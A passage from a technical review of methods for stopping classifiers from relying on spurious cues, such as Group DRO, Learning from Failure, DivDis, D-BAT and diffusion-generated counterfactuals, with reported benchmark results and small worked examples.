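An attribute label gives the value of a cue other than the target, such as the colour of an object in a shape task. The conflicting examples are those whose attribute and target labels disagree. The simplest method is to give these examples more weight and train as usual, which Mucsányi and colleagues call naive but say can work well. In the linear model with equal scales, a weight of (1 − ρ)/ρ on each conflicting example makes the two errors shrink at the same speed.

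Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) adjusts the weights during training. It divides the data into groups, one for each combination of label and attribute, so the toy grid has nine. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, while Group DRO looks for the network weights θ that minimise the loss of the worst group:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of L_g(θ)

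Here L_g(θ) is the average loss in group g. The training algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it picks a group at random, draws an example from it and multiplies the group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the example's loss. It then rescales the group weights to add up to 1 and updates the network on that example, scaling the update by the group's new weight. Groups with high losses therefore come to have the most influence on training.

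This objective doesn't prevent memorisation. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so it already satisfies Group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues found that the method helped much more if they stopped training early, before the network could fit everything:

| Dataset | Examples in the smallest group | Ordinary training | Group DRO, full training | Group DRO, early stopping |
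|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, hair colour correlated with gender | 1,387 | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, contradiction correlated with negation | 1,521 | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

A very strong penalty on large weights had a similar effect on the two image datasets. On Waterbirds, a penalty 10,000 times the usual size gave Group DRO a worst-group test accuracy of 84.6%. The same penalty lowered the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training to 21.3%, because a network that can't fit every example does best on average by fitting the smallest group poorly.

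Attribute labels can also be used to remove a cue from a network's internal features. Mucsányi and colleagues discuss DANN, a method that adds a second output to predict the attribute, such as colour. Training improves this output's predictions while changing the features to make the attribute harder to predict. When the features no longer contain information about colour, the rest of the network has to classify by something else.

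### Learning from Failure

Labelling every cue is expensive, so several methods try to find the conflicting examples without attribute labels. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) introduced an influential one. When the unwanted cue is easier to learn, the paper reports, the loss on diagonal examples quickly falls to zero. The loss on conflicting examples rises at first and starts to fall only when the diagonal loss is near zero, much as in the linear model with unequal cues. An example that a network gets wrong early in training is therefore probably a conflicting one.

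The method trains two networks at the same time. The biased network, f_B, is meant to learn the unwanted cue and nothing else. If p is the probability it gives to the correct class, its loss is

(1 − p^q) / q

where q is a number between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual loss, −log p, this multiplies the effect of each example by p^q. With q = 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its usual effect, while one with p = 0.1 keeps only 20%. The biased network therefore strengthens whatever it learned first and largely ignores its mistakes.

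The other network, f_D, is the one that people will use. It trains with the usual loss, but each example x has the weight

W(x) = loss of f_B on x / (loss of f_B on x + loss of f_D on x)

Suppose the task is to classify shapes, but the biased network relies on colour. For a red circle, it might give the correct class a probability of 0.99, while the other network gives it 0.9. The losses are then 0.01 and 0.105, so the weight is about 0.09. For a blue triangle, the probabilities might be 0.01 and 0.5. The losses are then 4.6 and 0.69, so the weight is about 0.87, roughly ten times that of the red circle.

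Nam and colleagues tested the method on Colored MNIST, in which each of the ten digits usually has its own colour and the task is to recognise the digit. The scores from 2020 are cue accuracies for the digit:

| Conflict share ρ | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77.6% | 85.4% | 84.5% |
| 2% | 62.3% | 80.5% | 76.3% |
| 1% | 50.3% | 74.0% | 71.3% |
| 0.5% | 35.3% | 63.4% | 59.7% |

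A network that used only colour would score 10%, so even at ρ = 0.5% a network trained in the ordinary way learned something about the digits. Learning from Failure did slightly better than Group DRO, which used the colour labels. Both methods got much worse as the conflicting examples became rarer. Half a percent of MNIST's 60,000 training images is 300, or about three for each of the 90 mismatched combinations of digit and colour.

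Learning from Failure doesn't need colour labels because it assumes that networks learn the unwanted cue first. That assumption is wrong if the cue people want is the easier one to learn. Mislabelled examples are probably a problem too. Networks tend to learn them late, as they do the real exceptions, so the method would give both a high weight.

### What happens when no conflicting examples exist

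As ρ falls to zero, all of these methods lose the signal they depend on. The upweighting factor (1 − ρ)/ρ grows without limit, but at ρ = 0 there are no examples with disagreeing cues left to upweight. Group DRO has only the diagonal groups left, and every cue fits all of them. In DANN, the colour label becomes identical to the class label, so the network can't remove colour information without also removing class information.

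Learning from Failure still weights examples differently, since some pictures are blurrier or more unusual than others. It may give difficult red circles more weight than easy ones. But a colour rule fits both, so no choice of weights makes that rule fit the training data worse than a shape rule does.

Methods from 2025 and 2026 find exceptions in new ways, but most still need the data to contain some. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the positions of examples in a trained network's feature space. If most circles are red and most stars are purple, a purple circle may lie closer to the average star than to the average circle. The method treats such misplaced examples as exceptions. It averages the typical and misplaced members of each class with equal weight, then uses the result to suppress the features in which the two groups differ. In the paper's experiments, this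 improved worst-group accuracy by about 20 points on average over ordinary training.

They prove that the misplaced examples are exactly the exceptions in a simple two-class model if

B²(1 − 2ρ) > 1

where B is the scale of the unwanted cue relative to the wanted one. This has the same form as the condition that Fazla and Hashemi derived for a network to learn the unwanted cue first. The method also takes the presence of misplaced examples as its evidence that an unwanted cue exists. In a diagonal dataset, where colour and shape always agree, no example is misplaced for this reason, so the dataset would look free of spurious correlations.

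Fazla and Hashemi use a biased network to choose a small training set. After each pass through the data, they give more weight to the examples with the lowest loss, which pushes the network further towards the easy cue. They then train a second network to correct the biased network's predictions, and score how difficult each example is for each network. On Waterbirds, an ordinary network trained on a selected 10% of the data had a worst-group accuracy 11.3 points higher than one trained on all of it. The selection has only about 480 pictures, and the full training set has 240 in which the cues conflict. Without conflicting examples, the second network would have almost nothing to correct.

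### Information from class names and edited pictures

In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) supply the missing information without collecting off-diagonal examples. They use the name of the thing that people want to classify. For Waterbirds, the word "bird" is enough to rule out the background as the thing to classify.

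Their method gives this word to CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, and records which parts of each picture CLIP associates with the word. It then trains a network to separate the features in those parts from the rest, and classifies using only the bird features. This can work even when some combinations of bird and background are missing from the training data. But it relies on CLIP to find the right region and, like Grad-CAM, probably couldn't separate the colour of a circle from its shape.

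Off-diagonal examples can also be made by editing existing ones. If an editor turns a red circle blue, the decision to keep the label "class 1" supplies the missing information that the label depends on shape rather than colour. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) studies what happens when one program proposes such edits and another, the validator, decides whether the label still applies.

Editing has an advantage when there are many unwanted cues. In one of Alavi's experiments, the task was to tell cats from dogs in 8,000 training images, each with four added cues that matched the label 95% of the time. The chance that all four cues disagree with the label in the same image is 0.05⁴, so the expected number of such images in the whole training set is only 0.05. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 34.4%. A network trained on images with all four cues randomised reached 70.9%, close to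 the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone.

Mistakes by the validator can make the model learn an unwanted cue. Suppose the wanted cue is shape, the edits randomise colour, and size still matches the label perfectly. If the editor turns a small circle into a small triangle and the validator keeps the label "class 1", shape no longer fits every example but size does. Alavi proves for a linear model that a single such mistake can make the trained model rely entirely on the cue that the edits left unchanged. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, one mistake reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. Deep networks were less affected, but 5% bad edits still lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4% on a version of Waterbirds in which the edits changed the background but not a second cue, a watermark.

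Alavi's best results also used exact edits, which are possible only when the researcher has built the pictures from separate parts. On the standard Waterbirds set, exact edits gave a worst-group accuracy of 94.0%, edits from an image generator 80.0%, and ordinary training 74.1%. The generated edits rarely damaged the bird, but they often failed to change the background. On CelebA, training with generated edits did no better than ordinary training.

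### Choosing which examples to label

When off-diagonal inputs exist but have no labels, labelling at random is a wasteful way to find them. If they make up a fraction ρ of the inputs, finding one takes 1/ρ labels on average, which is 20 labels at ρ = 5% and 200 at ρ = 0.5%. If the cues are known and a program can read them, the program can pick out the conflicting inputs, such as blue triangles. Otherwise, one can ask for labels on the inputs where the model is least certain or, in a related approach, where several trained classifiers disagree.

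Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, tested the use of a single model's uncertainty. They started with a small labelled set and a large unlabelled pool, and gave each input in the pool the score

a(x) = −max over classes i of p(yᵢ | x)

where p(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model gives to class i. The score is highest when even the model's favourite class has a low probability. They labelled the inputs with the highest scores, retrained the model on the larger set and repeated the process.

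On Waterbirds, a pretrained model that chose which pictures to have labelled reached the final accuracy of random selection with a fifth as many labels. With the same number of labels, it was 11 points more accurate on a balanced test, mainly because it did about 25 points better on pictures of birds with the wrong background. It selected these pictures far more often than chance, although it was given no information that the background mattered. The reduction in labels was smaller on other data. Random selection needed 1.8 times as many labels for camera-trap photographs and 1.3 times as many for Amazon reviews.

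Networks that started from random weights gained nothing from this method, and some did worse than with random selection. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes the relevant features easier to separate. A linear classifier could identify the combination of bird and background much better from the features of pretrained networks than from those of networks trained from scratch. This makes sense because a network that has learned only colour will confidently put a blue triangle in class 3, and would be uncertain only if it also gave some weight to shape.

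The amount of pretraining data seemed to matter more than the size of the network. On the camera-trap photographs, a model pretrained on the smaller version of ImageNet did no better than random selection. Two models pretrained on the larger version did better than random selection, and they performed about equally well despite differing in size.

The method can only select examples from the available pool. If the pool is also diagonal, the method may select blurred red circles for labelling, but their labels won't show whether the class depends on colour or shape.

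### The Whac-A-Mole problem

Examples that separate the wanted cue from one other cue may leave a third still correlated with it. If circles are always red and small in training, adding large red circles shows that size doesn't matter, but colour and shape still agree.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, showed that reducing a network's reliance on one cue can increase its reliance on another. In their UrbanCars dataset, the task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. Each picture also has a city or country background and an extra object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training pictures, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both match in 90.25% of the pictures and neither does in 0.25%, or about 20 of 8,000.

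The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when one or both of these cues point to the wrong class:

| Training method | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO with background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO with object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO with both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
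| Learning from Failure | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 |

With labels for only one cue, Group DRO reduced the network's reliance on that cue but more than doubled the accuracy drop for the other. Learning from Failure, which uses no cue labels, had a similar problem because ordinary networks learn the two cues at different times. After one pass through the data, a network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of test pictures and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. A biased network that relies on the cue it learns first will therefore identify exceptions to the background cue much better than exceptions to the object cue.

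Alavi explains the effect with a linear model in which each cue adds its strength to the score of the class it indicates. Suppose the car's body has strength 2, the background 3 and the object 1.5. When only the background is wrong, the correct class leads by 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5. If training then removes the network's reliance on the object, the correct class trails by 1, because it no longer gets the object's 1.5. But in the worst case, when the background and object are both wrong, the same change reduces the deficit from 2.5 to 1. The UrbanCars results fit this pattern, since every method in the table reduced the drop for pictures with both cues wrong.

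In this model it isn't always necessary to correct every unwanted cue. If training removes the background instead, the car's body outweighs the object by 0.5 in the worst case, so every picture with an intact car is classified correctly. It makes sense, then, to correct the strongest unwanted cue first. Alavi found similar changes in photographs of birds with both a background and a watermark. Correcting for the background lowered accuracy on pictures with only a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Correcting for both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

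The problem also occurs in ordinary photographs. Many pictures of cartons in ImageNet have a Chinese watermark, and Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that networks use it to recognise cartons. Retraining a network's last layer on restyled images made it rely less on texture but more on the watermark. They got better results by training a separate final layer for each kind of edited image, along with a classifier that sets each layer's weight. On UrbanCars, this reduced the three drops to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. However, the method requires someone to name the unwanted cues in advance and have a way to edit them.

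New examples can introduce another shortcut. Mucsányi and colleagues imagine a collection of pictures in which every fish is in a fisherman's hands. Adding pictures of fish in water breaks that correlation, but a network might then use the water to recognise fish. They suggest testing the retrained model for further shortcuts, adding examples that break any it has learned, and repeating until another shortcut would be harder to learn than the task itself. These tests can still miss a cue that nobody suspected.

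## Training several classifiers and choosing among them later

We can train several classifiers that all fit the diagonal data but use different cues, and decide afterwards which one to keep. Satisfying both the company that sorts by colour and the one that sorts by shape takes two models, one for each cue. We can then choose between them using the label of a single blue triangle.

Training the same network from several random starts usually isn't enough, because the copies tend to learn the same cue, as they did on coloured dSprites. The classifiers have to be trained to disagree, and this has to happen on pictures in which the cues conflict, because they must all give the right labels on the training pictures. The pictures with conflicting cues don't need labels. If two classifiers give different answers for the same unlabelled blue triangles, they can't both be following colour.

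### How DivDis works

Lee and colleagues' version of this idea is DivDis, short for "Diversify and Disambiguate". It needs a labelled source dataset, which can be diagonal, and an unlabelled target dataset in which the cues sometimes conflict. DivDis trains one network with several heads. The shared part of the network extracts features from a picture, and each head is a small final layer that produces a separate answer from these features. Most of the experiments use two heads.

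Each training step takes some pictures from both datasets and adds up three kinds of loss:

1. **Fitting the labels.** Every head has the usual loss, −log p, on the source pictures. This loss is known as cross-entropy.
2. **Independence.** Every pair of heads has a penalty equal to the mutual information between their answers on the target pictures. This measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's.
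3. **No constant answers.** Every head has a penalty if the classes it predicts on the target pictures are much more or less common than expected. The expected shares are usually those in the source data.

The third term is there to stop a head from minimizing the second by putting every target picture in class 1. A constant answer has zero mutual information with any other head's answers.

The mutual information between two heads is

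I = the sum, over all pairs of classes a and b, of P(a, b) × log₂ [ P(a, b) / (P₁(a) × P₂(b)) ]

where P(a, b) is the share of target pictures that the first head puts in class a and the second in class b, and P₁ and P₂ are the shares for each head separately. With two equally common classes, I is 1 bit if the heads always agree. It is 0 if the second head's answers are evenly split whichever class the first head chooses.

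In a small experiment with points on a plane, the two heads first learned almost the same rule and began to differ only after they had started to fit the labels. A training step takes about twice as much time and memory as an ordinary one because the network processes two sets of pictures.

To choose a head, DivDis ranks the target pictures by how far apart the heads' predictions are:

d(x) = the sum, over all pairs of heads i and j, of |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)|

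A person labels the pictures at the top of this list, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most of them right. If one head uses colour and the other shape, the list starts with pictures in which the two conflict, so a single label can be enough, as it was on MNIST-CIFAR. Most of the other experiments used 16 labels. A person can also choose a head without target labels by using Grad-CAM to compare the heads on a training picture.

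Labelling random target pictures also works, but less efficiently. Lee and colleagues give a number of random labels that is enough to find the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ:

m = 2 × (ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

Here Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best. If one of two heads is always right and the other is right half the time, the formula gives 36 labels for 95% confidence. That is very cautious, since labelling any picture on which the heads disagree reveals the better one, and five random pictures include at least one such picture 97% of the time. Adding heads raises the number of labels only slightly, but reducing Δ raises it a lot. With Δ = 0.1, the formula gives almost 900 labels for two heads.

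### D-BAT, and the difference between independence and opposition

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method at about the same time. Their method, D-BAT, trains separate models one after another. It trains the first in the ordinary way, so that model will probably use the easiest cue. The second has to fit the same labels, but it also has a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled pictures. With two classes, 0 and 1, the penalty for a picture is

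−log [ p₁(0) × p₂(1) + p₁(1) × p₂(0) ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities. The expression in brackets is the probability that the models give different answers if each picks its answer at random according to its own probabilities. Suppose the first model gives class 1 a probability of 0.99. If the second gives it 0.9, the penalty is about 2.2, and if the second gives it 0.1, the penalty falls to about 0.11. With more classes, D-BAT treats one model's favourite class as class 1 and combines all the others into class 0.

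Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in the smallest diagonal dataset, with two colours and two shapes. If the first model uses only colour and the unlabelled pictures come only from the two off-diagonal cells, the best second model uses only shape, because the only answer that differs from the colour model's in each of those cells is the one based on shape.

DivDis trains classifiers to be independent, while D-BAT trains them to give opposite answers. Lee and colleagues rejected simple disagreement because a classifier and its exact reverse disagree about every target picture even though they use the same feature. Pagliardini and colleagues object that mutual information, which DivDis minimises, is the wrong measure. If colour and shape conflict in every unlabelled picture, a colour classifier and a shape classifier always give opposite answers. Each answer then determines the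 other, so the mutual information is as high as for two identical classifiers.

Both objections are correct, but they apply to different unlabelled data. For two equally common classes, a perfect colour classifier and a perfect shape classifier would compare as follows:

| Unlabelled pictures in which the cues conflict | How often the classifiers agree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 bit |
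| 25% | 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 75% | 25% | 0.19 bits |
| 100% | 0% | 1 bit |

DivDis should therefore work best when the cues conflict in half of the unlabelled pictures, and D-BAT when they conflict in all of them. Neither can separate the cues if the unlabelled pictures are diagonal too.

With three classes, neither disagreement with colour nor independence from it is enough to single out shape. In the three-by-three grid, a rule that disagrees with colour in all six off-diagonal cells can still give either of two answers in each, so 64 of the 729 rules that fit the training data qualify. Independence is stricter. If the unlabelled pictures fill all nine cells evenly, a rule that is independent of colour must give the same mix of answers for every colour. The diagonal cells require class 1 for red, class 2 for green and class 3 for blue, so that mix must contain each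 class once. Each colour's two off-diagonal cells can then be filled in two ways, which leaves 8 rules in total. Shape is one of them, and which one the network learns depends on its inductive biases.

### Results on diagonal and natural data

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on datasets from which they had removed every exception to the correlation. The table shows worst-group accuracy:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best of two earlier methods | DivDis |
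|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| CelebA-CC, open mouth correlated with lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA-CC, attractiveness correlated with smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| MultiNLI-CC | 22.8% | 40.5% | 71.5% |

When the researchers used target labels to pick the better member of the ordinary two-member ensemble, its score on Waterbirds-CC rose only from 34.8% to 36.0%, so most of the improvement in DivDis comes from training the heads to make different predictions. On MNIST-CIFAR, where the task was to recognise the photograph, DivDis was over 75% accurate, while ordinary training and the two earlier methods, JTT and Group DRO, did no better than chance.

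DivDis did better with 4 target labels than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. One of these methods added the labelled pictures to the training set, and the other used them to retrain the network's last layer. The comparison isn't entirely even, because DivDis had also trained on unlabelled target pictures that included every combination of the cues, but it suggests that such pictures are very useful.

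D-BAT produced similar improvements on artificial data. Pagliardini and colleagues used coloured digits and two sets of composite images, and report the accuracy of the better of two models on the harder cue:

| Harder cue | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled pictures like the test set | D-BAT, unlabelled pictures of other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of a coloured digit | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
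| Clothing beside a digit | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Photograph beside a digit | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |

The unlabelled composites in the last column showed classes such as frogs and cats, although the task was to tell cars from trucks. For the coloured digits, the researchers left shapes 5 to 9 out of training and used them as unlabelled data. This made the task easier, and ordinary training also did better, at 27.1%. The unlabelled pictures therefore don't have to show the same classes as the task, but with photographs it helped a lot when they did.

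Results on natural data are more mixed. On Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from a new hospital, D-BAT reached 93.1% accuracy, compared with 80.3% for ordinary training. DivDis reached 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that could use the same kind of unlabelled images. But on photographs of household and office items, D-BAT's better model scored 51.1% and an ordinary one 50.4%. DivDis also made only a small difference on chest X-rays, raising the AUC for collapsed lungs from 0.717 to 0.737 in patients without a drain. The AUC for patients with a drain was 0.902.

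The four-picture collages are a harder test, because all four cues match the label. Lee and colleagues measured how well the best head recognised each one:

| Method | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| DivDis, two heads | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| DivDis, four heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |

Guessing between two classes gives 50% accuracy, so even with four heads DivDis hardly learned to classify by the photograph. If that cue were needed at deployment, no number of labels would help in choosing among the heads, because none of them uses it.

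Users can also postpone the choice until the classifiers disagree in use. When two confident models contradict each other, D-BAT's average of their predictions is close to 50%, which can be a signal to ask a person. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles on five classes of CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on pictures from other classes. Ordinary ensembles were often more than 90% confident, whereas D-BAT's confidence was mostly below 70%.

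### The HappyFaces benchmark

In these experiments, the researchers decided in advance which cue was right. The company Aligned AI made a benchmark, HappyFaces, that requires an algorithm to learn both cues. Each image shows a smiling or unsmiling face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. In the labelled set, every smiling face has "HAPPY" written on it and every unsmiling face has "SAD". The labels are therefore consistent with classifying either the expression or the text, and Aligned AI points out that people might want either.

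The algorithm also gets an unlabelled set of images with all four combinations of face and word, but isn't told which combination each image shows. It has to return one classifier for expressions and one for words. The test contains the four combinations in equal numbers.

The difficulty depends on the mix rate, the share of unlabelled images in which the word and the expression conflict. Aligned AI measures performance by the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers are more than 90% accurate, and by the average performance at mix rates from 0% to 30%. A good method should need few conflicting images, and the long-term aim is a method that needs only one.

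When it released the benchmark, Aligned AI reported that its own method, then unpublished, scored 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and averaged 0.903 over mix rates from 0% to 30%. A classifier that is always right when the cues agree and guesses when they conflict would score 0.75, so these results are less impressive than they look. DivDis worked best at a mix rate of around 50%, as the calculation of mutual information predicts.

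As a simple alternative, one reader suggested sorting the unlabelled images into four clusters and using the labelled images to identify the two in which the word and the expression agree. There are two ways to pair these with the other two clusters, and each gives one of the required classifiers. This would work only if the clusters matched the four combinations of word and expression, and an algorithm might instead group the faces by hair colour or lighting.

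### How much depends on the unlabelled data

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, examined when DivDis and D-BAT work and when they fail. They assumed that someone always picks the best of the trained classifiers, so any failures in their experiments come from the training stage.

Benoit and colleagues start with points in a square. The labelled points lie in the top left and bottom right quarters, so a horizontal line and a vertical line both separate the classes. The first classifier uses the horizontal line, but the vertical one is correct. To compare DivDis fairly with D-BAT, they use a version of DivDis that also trains its classifiers in sequence.

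If all the unlabelled points are in the other two quarters, the two cues always conflict. D-BAT then finds the vertical line, while DivDis finds a diagonal one, because a classifier that is independent of the first has to agree with it on half of these points. If the unlabelled points cover the whole square evenly, DivDis finds the vertical line. D-BAT then produces the reverse of the first classifier, which gets the training labels wrong. When the cues conflict in a share q of the points, with q between 0.5 and 1, the angle between DivDis's line and the correct one is

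arctan[(2q − 1) / q]

This is 0° at q = 0.5, about 34° at q = 0.75 and 45° at q = 1.

The same pattern appeared on MNIST-CIFAR, where accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the unlabelled data moved away from the best share for each method. Changing the weight of the disagreement penalty didn't make up for this.

The effect was much smaller on CelebA photographs. The task was to recognise hair colour, which always matched gender in the training data, and the table shows average accuracy:

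| Unlabelled photographs in which the cues conflict | D-BAT | DivDis, trained in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| all | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| half | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| none | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method does best where the theory predicts, but only by one or two points. Accuracy fell by about ten points or more when there were no conflicting photographs. It is therefore uncertain how much the exact share of conflicting photographs matters outside artificial data. Accuracy in the worst group may also have changed more than the average shows.

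Someone who has only unlabelled pictures may not know in what share of them the cues conflict. Benoit and colleagues suggest estimating this share and combining the two penalties accordingly, or collecting unlabelled data with a suitable share. Both would be easier if the cues were already known, but sometimes they are not.

Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge another weakness of D-BAT. If the unlabelled pictures look different from the training pictures, the second model can learn to tell the two sets apart. It can then use colour on the training pictures and reverse its answers on the unlabelled ones, without learning shape. The researchers think large networks can learn to do this more easily, which would explain why these networks needed a much weaker penalty in the experiments.

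### Architecture, pretraining and the number of heads

The choice of network also matters. Benoit and colleagues tried several combinations of architecture and pretraining on Waterbirds-CC and on the photographs of household and office items. Using the second-best combination instead of the best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. No combination was best on both datasets, and accuracy on ImageNet was a poor predictor of accuracy on either one. A vision transformer pretrained with a method called DINO was third best on ImageNet but failed completely with DivDis on both datasets.

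Extra heads did not compensate for a poor choice of network, even though they give more chances to find the right cue. With the second-best network for each method, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC was 57.1% with either two or five models, while DivDis went from 49.4% to 48.4%, which is about chance. DivDis's performance dropped with as many as 64 heads.

On the collages, four heads recognised every part of the image better than two did, so extra heads can help when there are more cues to find. But Waterbirds-CC has only two known cues. If neither of two heads has learned to recognise the bird well, a third may learn another unhelpful rule.

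The best network can also depend on the unlabelled data. To demonstrate this, Benoit and colleagues divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and made this grouping the task. They also used two artificial ways of labelling the same photographs, one that a plain feed-forward network learns easily and one that suits a ResNet18. The training set contained only photographs on which all three labellings agreed. They then trained both networks with D-BAT:

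| Unlabelled photographs | Feed-forward network | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| always contradict the labelling that suits the feed-forward network | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| always contradict the labelling that suits ResNet18 | 55.4% | 77.0% |

In each row, the other artificial labelling matched the true one half the time. D-BAT worked when the unlabelled photographs contradicted whatever its first model had learned, and did little better than guessing when they didn't. The researchers designed the data to produce this reversal, so the result shows what can happen rather than what usually does. They ran this experiment only with D-BAT.

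### Why different rules can all be useless

Benoit and colleagues also prove that a set of classifiers can be as varied as these methods require without containing a single good one. Take two classes and four unlabelled pictures. The table shows seven rules, with a tick where the rule's answer is correct:

| Rule | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
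| B | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| C | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| D | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| E | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| F | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| G | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |

Because there are only two classes, two rules give the same answer exactly when both are right or both are wrong. Every pair of rules in the table agrees on at most two of the four pictures, and no rule gets more than two right. If the rules also fit the training data, they meet the diversity requirement, but the best of them is no better than guessing.

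Benoit and colleagues also state a general result, that N pictures allow 2N − 1 such rules. Their proof uses the Hadamard code, a set of 2N strings of zeros and ones in which any two strings differ in at least half of their N positions. They flip the same positions in every string so that one string becomes the correct labelling. This doesn't change how many positions any two strings differ in, so every other string is wrong on at least half of the pictures. They state the result for any N, but the code doesn't exist for every N. With three pictures, for example, no five rules meet the conditions. The code exists whenever N is a power of two, so 1,024 pictures allow 2,047 useless rules.

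The proposition shows only that such sets exist. Training is unlikely to produce rules like these, because networks learn some rules much more readily than others. Benoit and colleagues measured this by checking how consistently networks learned a rule from different random starts, and found that the classifiers from DivDis and D-BAT were still ones that networks learn easily. Pagliardini and colleagues similarly describe D-BAT as searching for a good rule among the few simplest, not necessarily the simplest one.

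These methods therefore still depend on which cues the network learns most easily, but less than ordinary training does, because they can work when the cue that people want is only the second or third easiest to learn. They may still miss a cue that is very hard to learn, like the photographs in the collages.

### Generating the inputs for disagreement

Unlabelled pictures with conflicting cues may be hard to collect, so some researchers generate them. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called DiffDiv. It trains a diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise, on a diagonal dataset. It then trains classifiers to disagree on the pictures the model generates.

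DiffDiv relies on the diffusion model being imperfect, since a model that reproduced its training data perfectly would generate only diagonal pictures. Early in training, the model generates many new combinations of cues, but the pictures are poor. Later, it draws recognisable objects and still sometimes combines a familiar colour with the wrong shape. With even more training, it matches the data so closely that new combinations become rare. The researchers therefore have to stop training at the right time. On coloured dSprites, they tracked the new combinations with a classifier trained on the full grid, which isn't available to someone with only diagonal data.

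They trained 100 classifiers on each of three datasets and tried five ways to penalise similar answers. The table shows the share of classifiers that still relied mainly on the network's favourite cue, under whichever penalty reduced it most:

| Dataset and favourite cue | No disagreement penalty | Real pictures with conflicting cues | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dSprites, colour | 100% | 84% | 89% |
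| UTKFace, ethnicity | 100% | 62% | 77% |
| CelebA, pale skin | 100% | 86% | 91% |

These results support a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that generated pictures are enough to remove the dependence on shortcut cues. Most classifiers kept the favourite cue even with real conflicting pictures. The penalties also made the classifiers worse at the original task. On coloured dSprites, average accuracy on diagonal pictures fell from 100% to about 79% under the two penalties that worked best with generated pictures.

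If someone chooses among the classifiers afterwards, only one needs to use the wanted cue well, even if most use colour. With generated pictures, at most 2 of the 100 dSprites classifiers matched shape more often than any other cue, and even those may not have been very accurate.

In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) use no extra pictures. They train their classifiers to disagree on training examples that are difficult for the ensemble. To make this practical for ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images, they compare one random pair of classifiers at a time and train only the last two layers.

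On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, a single model scored 37.9%, five classifiers trained this way scored 43.0% together, and fifty scored 50.6%. Fifty ordinary classifiers with varied training settings scored 42.5%. Averaging the answers of more classifiers can improve the score, even though extra heads didn't help Benoit and colleagues find the right cue. D-BAT and DivDis, with five classifiers each, scored 37.8% and 36.3%, so neither improved on the single model.

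This approach is less promising for a diagonal dataset, where the cues agree even in the difficult examples. If two classifiers disagree about such an example, at least one of them has the label wrong.

### Better disagreement losses and faster selection

Gradient descent can't directly optimize how often two classifiers disagree, because the count jumps when an answer changes, so training has to use a smooth substitute. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that two existing substitutes can fail even with unlimited data and a model that can represent any rule. A classifier can get the best possible score on the substitute without maximizing how much more it disagrees with the other classifier on target data than on source data.

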